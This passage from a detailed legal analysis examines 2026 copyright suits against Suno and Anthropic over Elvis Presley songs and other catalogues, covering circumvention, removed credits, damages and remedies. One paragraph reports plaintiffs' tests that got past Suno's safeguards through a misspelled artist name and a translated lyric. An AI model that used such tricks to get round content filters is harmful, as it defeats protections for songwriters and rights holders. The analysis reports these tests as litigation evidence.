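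Suno also argues that the record companies lack standing, or the right to sue, on the circumvention claim because the lock belongs to YouTube, which is not a plaintiff. The statute lets "any person injured" by a violation sue, so standing depends on what the songs' owners lost. Suno might say that they lost a fraction of a cent for one play of each song. The owners could reply that Suno avoided paying for a licence to use the files. The Elvis publishers have a less direct connection to the lock than the record companies, because their claims are about compositions. But a lock on a recording also controls access to the song in it, and nothing in the statute limits the claim to owners of recordings.

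#### Bright Data

Busch originally gave a larger role to Bright Data, an Israeli data-collection company. In August, Round Hill sued both Suno and Bright Data, alleging that Suno had used Bright Data's tools to scrape millions of tracks from YouTube and other platforms (Complete Music Update's *Round Hill joins the AI lawsuit party, targets Suno and Anthropic* (2026)). On 19 October, Round Hill and Gerencia 360 Music dropped Bright Data from their cases without giving a reason but kept the right to sue it again, according to PayAuthors' *Round Hill Music and Gerencia 360 Music drop web-scraping company Bright Data* (2026).

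Two days later, the music company Reservoir sued Suno over 1,050 compositions, alleging that Suno had both ripped songs with YT-DLP and scraped them with Bright Data's tools (PayAuthors' *Reservoir also sues Suno over 1,050 compositions* (2026)). Busch filed that suit too, according to PayAuthors' *Elvis Presley's rights holders sue Anthropic over 274 songs* (2026).

Press reports on the Elvis suit name only Suno as a defendant and do not mention Bright Data. Busch may still describe Bright Data's tools in the complaint, as he did for Reservoir. That would make little difference to the claim about YouTube, because Suno's admission about YT-DLP already supports it.

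### What lock did Anthropic break?

The logins, paywalls and CAPTCHAs in the claim against Anthropic are easier to classify than YouTube's cipher. A password controls access to the page behind it, and a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors, probably does too. But a federal judge in New York held in December 2025 that robots.txt, a file websites use to ask crawlers to stay away, is not a lock. He compared it to a sign asking people to keep off the grass.

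It is hard to show that Anthropic bypassed any of these locks, because the plaintiffs' own account of how the lyrics reached Claude mostly involves none. Common Crawl collects pages that anyone can open. EleutherAI's volunteers gathered the YouTube subtitles in The Pile, so if anyone bypassed a protection to get them, it was not Anthropic. The pirated books came from sites that offered them freely. Downloading such collections may infringe copyright, but it is not circumvention if the files are unlocked.

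The claim is more plausible for the crawler Anthropic ran itself. Anthropic's published policy says the crawler does not try to bypass CAPTCHAs, but a policy does not prove what the software did. The crawler's logs would show whether it ever logged in to a lyrics service or got past a CAPTCHA on one. Until the plaintiffs have logs showing that it did, or a website operator willing to testify, this is one of the weakest parts of their case.

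### Three ways to clean a web page

The claim about removed credits concerns a routine step in preparing training data. A lyrics page contains menus, advertisements and links as well as the song, so developers use an extraction program to keep only the main text. In Round Hill's complaint against Anthropic, Busch alleges that the company tested at least three of these programs: Readability, Newspaper and jusText. Anthropic allegedly rejected jusText because it left in copyright notices and ownership details, and chose Newspaper because it removed them more thoroughly. Music Business Worldwide reports that, according to Round Hill, Anthropic considered this material "boilerplate" and "useless junk". Law360 reports that the Elvis plaintiffs also accuse Anthropic of stripping identifying information.

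If the quotations are accurate, they show that someone at Anthropic thought the notices were worthless as training text. They don't show that anyone wanted to hide an infringement, which is the plaintiffs' inference. Removing the notices has an innocent explanation, because a model trained on a million pages that end with "All rights reserved" will tend to add the phrase to its own answers. "Boilerplate" is also the ordinary engineering term for repeated page elements, and jusText's developers describe their program as a tool for removing it.

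Newspaper, a program for collecting news articles, was not designed to discard credits either. It returns the title, authors and text as separate items. Anthropic's engineers may have kept all of them or only the text, and only their code and stored data would show which. Whether a credit is kept also depends on its position. Some lyrics sites print the songwriters' names directly under the last verse, where an extraction program might keep them. All three programs are free, so the plaintiffs could run them on archived pages for "Don't Be Cruel" and see which credits each one removes.

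#### Two states of mind

Section 1202 requires the plaintiffs to prove that Anthropic removed the information intentionally and that it knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that the removal would "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" an infringement. A deliberate choice of Newspaper would be strong evidence of intentional removal, but much weaker evidence of what Anthropic knew about the consequences.

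The Ninth Circuit applied the second requirement strictly in *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018). Two photographers sued a company whose software removed hidden credit information from pictures of houses for sale. They lost because they could show only that the missing credits might someday help an infringer. The judges wanted evidence that future infringement was likely, such as a pattern of past infringement that the company knew about.

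In *Concord v. Anthropic*, Anthropic argued that the music publishers had not adequately alleged that it knew removing the credits would help conceal infringement. In October 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss the claim, pointing to the allegation that Anthropic had deliberately chosen Newspaper because it removed more of this information than the alternatives. The Elvis plaintiffs are in the same court with much the same claim, so they also have a good chance of surviving a motion to dismiss.

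The plaintiffs would need to show more than that to win. They could argue that a model trained on lyrics with the credits left in might print the credits too, and that users would then know somebody owned the words. This argument is most persuasive when a user asks Claude for a new song and gets part of an old one. A user who asks for "All Shook Up" by title already knows that the song exists, so leaving out the notice conceals very little.

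### Does the copy have to be identical?

Courts also disagree about whether a defendant can violate section 1202 with a copy that differs from the original. In the leading California dispute, *Doe v. GitHub*, anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2022 over Copilot, an AI coding assistant that they said reproduced their code without the required credits and licence terms. Judge Jon Tigar dismissed the claim in 2024 because the programmers had not shown that Copilot produced identical copies. The Ninth Circuit agreed to consider the question before the rest of the case was finished, but no decision was known by early December 2026.

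The argument for a strict rule is that nobody "removes" a credit from a new work that never had one. Without the rule, every close imitation lacking a credit could lead to a second award on top of infringement damages. The programmers answer that the statute does not contain the word "identical", and that a copier should not escape liability by changing a few characters.

The strict rule would do little to weaken the claim about Anthropic's extraction tools. If Newspaper copied the words of "Don't Be Cruel" from a web page and left out the songwriters' names, the saved lyric would still be identical to the original. But the rule would seriously weaken any claim over reworded lyrics in Claude's answers, including the kind of song "for a modern audience" that the plaintiffs describe.

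It would also be a problem for claims over Suno's songs, because a newly generated performance is never identical to an existing recording. The plaintiffs could argue that the relevant work is the composition, but they would still need an output with the same words and tune.

They could instead argue that Suno removed the credits when it collected the audio, as Round Hill does in its own case. Round Hill says that Bright Data's browser leaves out the headers and footers of web pages, where ownership notices usually appear, and that choosing to leave them out amounts to choosing to remove the credits. This argument fits YouTube poorly, because a song's title and any credits normally appear just below the video. YT-DLP also includes the video's title in the file name by default.

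Suno has reportedly said that it does not use artists' names as training metadata, which could help the plaintiffs. If its engineers deleted those names from the files, that would be evidence of intentional removal, though Suno could reply that it deleted them to make imitation harder.

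## What else has Busch filed against AI companies, and what could the plaintiffs win?

Busch first made several of the allegations about locks and credits in complaints for other clients. Between 17 August and 6 November 2026, he filed at least seven lawsuits against AI companies, all in the Northern District of California. The two Elvis suits came late in that series.

Round Hill Music, an investment firm that manages $1.1 billion of music rights, was the first client. It owns or controls, at least in part, 14,364 compositions, including "Total Eclipse of the Heart", according to Music Business Worldwide. It sued Anthropic and Suno separately on 17 August. Attached to each complaint is a list of 500 compositions that Round Hill calls a representative sample. PayAuthors' *Round Hill Music sues Anthropic* (2026) lists the same three claims that the Elvis plaintiffs brought against Anthropic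 two months later.

Round Hill says each case could be worth more than $1 billion. At the maximum rate, its 500 songs come to $75 million, and it would need about 6,700 songs to reach $1 billion. It plans to add "potentially ten thousand or more", but a judge may not allow that. Universal and Sony tried to expand their Massachusetts case against Suno from 560 recordings to 61,026, according to Complete Music Update. The judge told them the extra recordings belonged in a parallel case, so they filed one in September over 60,202 recordings, as PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) reports.

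On 31 August Busch sued Suno on behalf of Gerencia 360 Music, a Californian company that specialises in Regional Mexican music. Reservoir sued Suno on 21 October in a suit that lists Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire". It also sued Anthropic that day, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno and Anthropic sued by Reservoir over songs by Joni Mitchell* (2026). The Elvis suit against Anthropic followed two days later.

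On 6 November Busch filed two cases against Suno, with consecutive case numbers. One was for the Elvis plaintiffs and the other for Eight Mile Style (the Eminem publisher that had lost to Spotify) and an affiliated company. The Eight Mile Style case covers 269 songs. The figure in The Source's *Eminem's Publisher Sues AI Platform Suno for Over $40 Million* (2026) comes from the copyright claim alone, since 269 songs at $150,000 each come to $40.35 million.

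### Eight Mile Style's amendment

Eight Mile Style expanded its complaint in November, but two reports disagree on what it added. Klein (2026), in *Eight Mile Style Adds 108 Tracks to Suno Suit, Calls Denials 'False'*, writes that the publisher added 108 tracks that Suno allegedly used for training. Zazoom's *La battaglia legale degli editori di Eminem contro Suno continua* (2026) describes 108 examples of Suno's output, with words or music traceable to 26 protected works. Zazoom's account is probably right, because the amount demanded stayed at $47.7 million, and 108 more songs would have added about $19 million at the rates Busch uses.

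If so, Eight Mile Style has about four examples for each of 26 songs, which make up just under a tenth of its list. That is better coverage than in the Elvis plaintiffs' case against Suno, which has nearly 50 recordings for 859 works. Having several outputs per song also makes a chance resemblance less likely.

The amended complaint also accuses Suno of stealing Eminem's voice and likeness, but Klein notes that it brings no separate claim over either. The publisher probably couldn't bring one, because a living performer's publicity right normally belongs to the performer, and Eminem is not a plaintiff.

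Federal rules let plaintiffs amend a complaint once without permission, up to 21 days after the defendant responds. The Elvis plaintiffs could therefore amend theirs to add Presley lyrics that Claude has generated, which would fill the largest gap in their case against Anthropic. They were not known to have done so by early December. Busch is also not known to have sued an AI company for a new client, or named a new defendant, since 6 November.

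### How much do the complaints share?

The complaints follow a common template. The same three lawyers from Busch's firm joined him in the Round Hill and Gerencia cases. His clients make the same three claims, over circumvention, missing credits and direct infringement, and the reported totals use the same amounts per song. Round Hill and Reservoir use identical wording to request the destruction of copies, covering "training datasets, internal repositories, model weights, and server infrastructure". Hetzscholdt says the Elvis and Eminem complaints against Suno share much of their technical and legal argument.

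The lawsuits also share much of their evidence. Round Hill, Gerencia and Reservoir all rely on the leaked Suno source code. Round Hill and Gerencia also quote Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, as saying in a promotional video, "Our models are taught to just continue a piece of music." Round Hill contrasts this with Suno's advertising, which presents the songs as wholly new. The remark is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it describes a training method, and a model that learned by continuing existing songs can still generate a new one. In the Anthropic cases, Busch reused the exchange about remaking songs for a modern audience.

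The complaints differ mostly because Busch's team ran similar tests on each client's own songs or artists. Round Hill alleges that Suno blocks a prompt naming the country singer Reba McEntire but accepts a misspelling of her name. The Elvis plaintiffs put Presley's name in the lyrics box. Gerencia's test is the most inventive, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno and Bright Data sued again by ‘Blurred Lines’ lawyer Richard Busch*. Suno refused to make a song from the Spanish lyrics of "15 Besos" but accepted an English translation and gave the result the Spanish title "Quince Besos".

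That title does not show that Suno's model had memorised the song, because anyone asked for a Mexican song about fifteen kisses might call it that. But the test suggests that Suno's lyrics filter compares wording and misses translations. Together, the three tests are decent evidence that people can easily get around Suno's safeguards, which matters for damages.

This evidence supports calling the suits a campaign by one legal team. It does not show that the clients planned them together, since lawyers with several similar cases routinely reuse their work. Similar rhetoric is even weaker evidence of coordination. Reservoir accuses Suno of basing its "entire business model" on infringement, but Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell, which have different lawyers, use the same phrase about Anthropic.

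Anthropic dismissed the Sony and Warner Chappell suit as "recycling allegations" (Hong, 2026, *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft*). It could say the same about Busch's suits, but repeating an allegation does not make it less true. Because the suits share allegations, a ruling in one could help or damage all of them. If Round Hill cannot prove that Anthropic chose a program because it removed credits, the Elvis plaintiffs will probably fail on that point as well. Proof about individual songs does not carry over, so Round Hill's example of Claude reproducing a James Brown lyric would be nearly useless in a claim over "All Shook Up".

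### The other publishers

Busch's clients are small compared with some of the other publishers suing Anthropic. The three largest music publishers, Sony, Universal and Warner Chappell, all use the Washington firm Oppenheim + Zebrak. Manatt represents BMG.

| Plaintiffs | Defendant | Filed | Works listed | Lead lawyers | Executives sued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, Concord, ABKCO | Anthropic | October 2023 | About 500 | Oppenheim + Zebrak | None |
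| Universal, Concord, ABKCO | Anthropic | January 2026 | Over 20,000 | Oppenheim + Zebrak | Amodei, Mann |
| BMG | Anthropic | March 2026 | 493 | Manatt | None |
| Round Hill | Anthropic and Suno | 17 August 2026 | 500 in each suit | Busch | None |
| Sony Music Publishing, Warner Chappell | Anthropic | 28 August 2026 | Tens of thousands | Oppenheim + Zebrak | Amodei, Mann |
| Gerencia 360 | Suno | 31 August 2026 | 444 registered works | Busch | None |
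| Reservoir | Suno | 21 October 2026 | 1,050 | Busch | None |
| Elvis plaintiffs | Anthropic | 23 October 2026 | 274 | Busch | None |
| Elvis plaintiffs | Suno | 6 November 2026 | 859 | Busch | None |
| Eight Mile Style | Suno | 6 November 2026 | 269 | Busch | None |

Oppenheim + Zebrak's two 2026 suits name Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another co-founder, Benjamin Mann. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell allege that Mann personally torrented at least five million pirated books in June 2021 and that Amodei approved it. The torrenting software uploads a file while downloading it, so the publishers also claim that the defendants distributed their songs to strangers. They list the songs they say were in those books separately from the songs they say Anthropic used in training. The Elvis plaintiffs are not known to have identified a pirated songbook containing any of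 their songs.

Suing executives puts personal pressure on the people who decide whether to settle. But it adds little to what a plaintiff can collect, because Anthropic can pay any likely award itself, and it gives the defence more claims to challenge. In the suit over 20,000 songs, Amodei has already won a dismissal, though the publishers may amend their claims.

The larger publishers also have better evidence that Claude reproduces lyrics. In their request for judgment before trial, Universal, Concord and ABKCO cite examples of it doing so even after Anthropic added safeguards, including with "White Christmas" (Music Business Worldwide's *Infringement on a massive scale*). Presley recorded that song, but Irving Berlin wrote it. Presley also recorded "Here Comes Santa Claus", which Sony and Warner Chappell name in their complaint. Owners of songs that Presley sang are therefore suing in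 several separate cases.

### What the numbers come to

A successful copyright owner can choose between statutory damages and its actual losses plus the infringer's profits. Marvin Gaye's family did well with losses and profits because the jury could see what "Blurred Lines" had earned. Nobody could trace much of Anthropic's revenue to "All Shook Up", so the Elvis plaintiffs would almost certainly do better with statutory damages.

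The law also sets damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumventing a lock and $2,500 to $25,000 for each removal of credits. The table counts one act of each kind per song.

| Basis of calculation | Per work | Anthropic suit (274) | Suno suit (859) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright minimum | $750 | $205,500 | $644,250 |
| Rate in the *Bartz* settlement | About $3,000 | $822,000 | $2,577,000 |
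| Copyright maximum, not wilful | $30,000 | $8,220,000 | $25,770,000 |
| Copyright maximum, wilful | $150,000 | $41,100,000 | $128,850,000 |
| Circumvention maximum | $2,500 | $685,000 | $2,147,500 |
| Removed credits maximum | $25,000 | $6,850,000 | $21,475,000 |
| All three maximums | $177,500 | $48,635,000 | $152,472,500 |

The $48.6 million total matches the demand of nearly $50 million that Law360 reported. The Suno total assumes that the Elvis plaintiffs claim the same three rates, which they probably do, because Eight Mile Style's $47.7 million equals $177,500 for each of its 269 songs. The two Suno totals add up to about $200 million, which fits Law360's "hundreds of millions". Any award over Presley's voice would be extra.

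Counting one act per song is a simplification, and a judge might count differently. If Anthropic got past a single login and then copied 200 lyrics, it could argue that it committed one act of circumvention. If Suno ripped twelve versions of "Can't Help Falling in Love" from YouTube, the publishers could argue that it committed twelve acts.

The credits claim has the highest minimum award, though its maximum is comparatively small. A plaintiff who proved it for all 274 songs would receive at least $685,000, more than three times the minimum for copying them.

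Totals in complaints can also include the same money twice. Gerencia's four claims add up to just over $165 million, including $66.6 million from Suno for copying 444 songs and another $66.6 million from Bright Data for helping to copy the same songs. The law allows only one statutory award per work when two defendants are jointly responsible for an infringement, so the realistic maximum was nearer $99 million even before Gerencia dropped Bright Data from the case.

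#### Registration

Owners of American works must register them with the Copyright Office before suing for infringement. To claim statutory damages or legal fees, they must generally have registered before the infringement began. Gerencia makes its claims over locks and credits for 1,174 works, but claims infringement for only the 444 it describes as registered. At the maximum rate for statutory damages, the other 730 would have added $109.5 million.

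The Elvis plaintiffs should have less trouble with timing, because publishers usually registered songs in the 1950s and 1960s, long before anyone trained a chatbot. But songs published before 1964 entered the public domain after 28 years unless someone renewed the registration, so the plaintiffs need renewal records for many of the titles. Publishers are unlikely to have overlooked "Don't Be Cruel", but they may have missed some of the minor songs from Presley's films.

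#### Wilfulness

An infringement is wilful if the defendant knew that it was infringing or recklessly ignored the risk. A finding of wilfulness would raise the maximum fivefold, though the jury would not have to award more.

The evidence of wilfulness against Anthropic is strongest for the pirated books. Round Hill's complaint quotes a message it attributes to an Anthropic co-founder, written when the second pirate collection became available to torrent: "[J]ust in time!" (Music Business Worldwide). This evidence would help the Elvis plaintiffs only with songs in those books. For lyrics copied from the web, Anthropic can argue that it reasonably believed training was fair use, and since June 2025 it can cite a federal judge who agreed. Anthropic knew from the Concord publishers' 2023 lawsuit that some song owners objected, but that doesn't prove it knew it was infringing.

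Reservoir alleges in its complaint that Suno's plan was "admittedly" to "infringe now, make billions by being the first mover" and settle cheaply later. But this is the lawyers' own description, and an internal Suno email to the same effect would be far more damaging. The tests of Suno's safeguards may help show recklessness, if Suno knew about the gaps and didn't fix them.

A jury would set the amount if either side asked for one, and juries can be generous. In a 1990s case over 440 television episodes, a judge awarded $20,000 per episode. The Supreme Court held that the defendant, a station owner named Feltner, was entitled to a jury, which then awarded $72,000 per episode. The case also helps Busch because the Ninth Circuit counted every episode separately, on the grounds that each had its own economic value. Under the same test, Anthropic would find it hard to argue that a songbook with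 fifty songs should count as one work.

### Will the cases reach a jury?

Most lawsuits settle, but Round Hill says it intends to take its cases to trial. Music Business Worldwide understands that the company chose Busch because it wanted a trial lawyer. Its chief executive, Josh Gruss, said, "We are not against artificial intelligence." He also said that Round Hill would not accept a resolution that deprived songwriters of "their rightful share of compensation", which does not rule out a settlement that paid them properly.

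The Elvis plaintiffs have made no such vow. Henderson reports that their representative, Lark-Marie Antón, said only that they protect their rights "vigorously". Authentic Brands Group earns its money by licensing famous names, so a paid licence would suit its business. The families and smaller publishers might prefer cash for past use, and so many owners could take some time to agree on how to divide an offer.

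#### The price in *Bartz*

The best-known benchmark for Anthropic is its $1.5 billion settlement with book authors, which covered about 480,000 books at roughly $3,000 each. If a jury had found wilful infringement and awarded the maximum damages, Anthropic would have owed about $72 billion, so it settled for around 2 percent of the most it could have owed.

The rate is a poor fit for the Elvis plaintiffs for two reasons. Anthropic was paying for its pirated library, not for training, which the judge had already ruled lawful. A song copied only from a public web page might be worth less in a settlement, or nothing if training on lyrics turns out to be lawful. The authors also had a certified class and an approaching trial that threatened the whole company, while the claims over 274 songs do not pose that threat.

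Sony and Warner Chappell argue that $1.5 billion was too little to deter a company of Anthropic's size. Deterrence is a legitimate reason for a higher award at trial, but it gives a defendant little reason to offer a larger settlement unless the defendant expects to lose.

At $3,000 a song, the Elvis plaintiffs would receive $822,000, but trying a federal copyright case can easily cost several million dollars. The suit therefore makes financial sense mainly if they expect a much higher rate, costs shared with Busch's other clients, or a licence worth more than the damages. Anthropic would not want to set a price near the maximum of $150,000 a song, because that rate would come to $3 billion for the 20,000 songs in the second Universal and Concord suit.

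#### Suno's licences

Warner's settlement with Suno included a licence and the sale of Songkick, a concert-listings service. BMG, which had never sued Suno, signed a licence with it in August 2026. According to Music Week, that deal settles Suno's past use of BMG's recordings and songs, and pays the artists and songwriters who choose to take part in future. BMG is still suing Anthropic.

Reservoir argues that these licences, and one with the music company Believe, all but prove Suno knew there was a market for training rights. American evidence rules may limit that argument, because they generally stop a plaintiff from using a settlement to prove that the disputed claim was valid. The prices are also secret, so outsiders can't tell what a Presley song would be worth on the same terms.

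Suno has more reason than Anthropic to settle. Investors valued it at $5.4 billion in June 2026, when it raised more than $400 million (Music Business Worldwide), but damages in the second Universal and Sony suit alone could in theory reach about $9 billion. Suno could not survive losing on everything, but paying each small publisher generously would encourage others to sue.

The licensing platform Jamendo and the duo The American Dollar dropped their suits against Suno in August 2026 with no publicly known gain. The American Dollar's suit was dismissed "with prejudice", so the duo cannot bring the same claims again.

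A deal with the Elvis plaintiffs would have to cover Presley's voice as well as the songs. Elvis Presley Enterprises could license the voice for a fee, perhaps with approval of each use, or insist that Suno block it. The owners of "Let's Twist Again" have no stake in Presley's voice and might be ready to settle sooner.

### Could a judge order the models destroyed?

An order to destroy model weights is the most drastic remedy in these complaints. It would destroy more than Presley's songs, because no particular group of weights in Claude or Suno holds "All Shook Up" and nothing else. Engineers have developed methods to make a model "unlearn" a text, but the right prompt or a little more training can often bring it back. To comply fully, a company would have to delete the model and train another without the songs, which for a leading chatbot would take months and an enormous amount of computing.

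The Copyright Act lets a judge order destruction "or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies at the end of a case. That wording allows milder orders, such as requiring Anthropic to delete the stored lyrics, keep them out of future training data and block them in Claude's answers. Anthropic already blocks the Concord publishers' lyrics under its agreement with them, so it would be hard to argue that blocking is impossible.

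No American court is known to have ordered a company to destroy a general-purpose AI model for copyright infringement. The nearest precedents are settlements in which the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, required companies to delete algorithms built on improperly collected data. In 2021, for example, the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete facial-recognition models it had trained on its users' pictures. The models in those settlements were far smaller and less widely used than Claude.

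A court is therefore unlikely to grant the request against Anthropic. Judges deciding on an injunction compare the harm to each side and ask whether money would be enough. The Concord publishers' request for a ban on training failed partly on the second question. Destroying a model over 274 lyrics would look disproportionate when people use it mostly for unrelated work and the law already provides damages for each song. The request is more useful as a bargaining position, since even a small chance of losing a product worth hundreds of billions of dollars is a large financial risk.

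The chance is somewhat better against Suno, because its models make only music and the unlicensed songs are central to what they do. The Munich court ruled for GEMA in July and ordered Suno to disclose its revenue and pay damages, which are still to be set. The judgment is not final.

The threat is also weaker because a judge can order destruction only as part of a final judgment, which could be years away, and AI companies replace their models every few months. When Suno announced the Warner deal, it said it would release new models trained on licensed music and retire the old ones. By the time a court ruled, its order might cover only models the company no longer offered, unless the plaintiffs could show that their songs had been carried over into the new ones.
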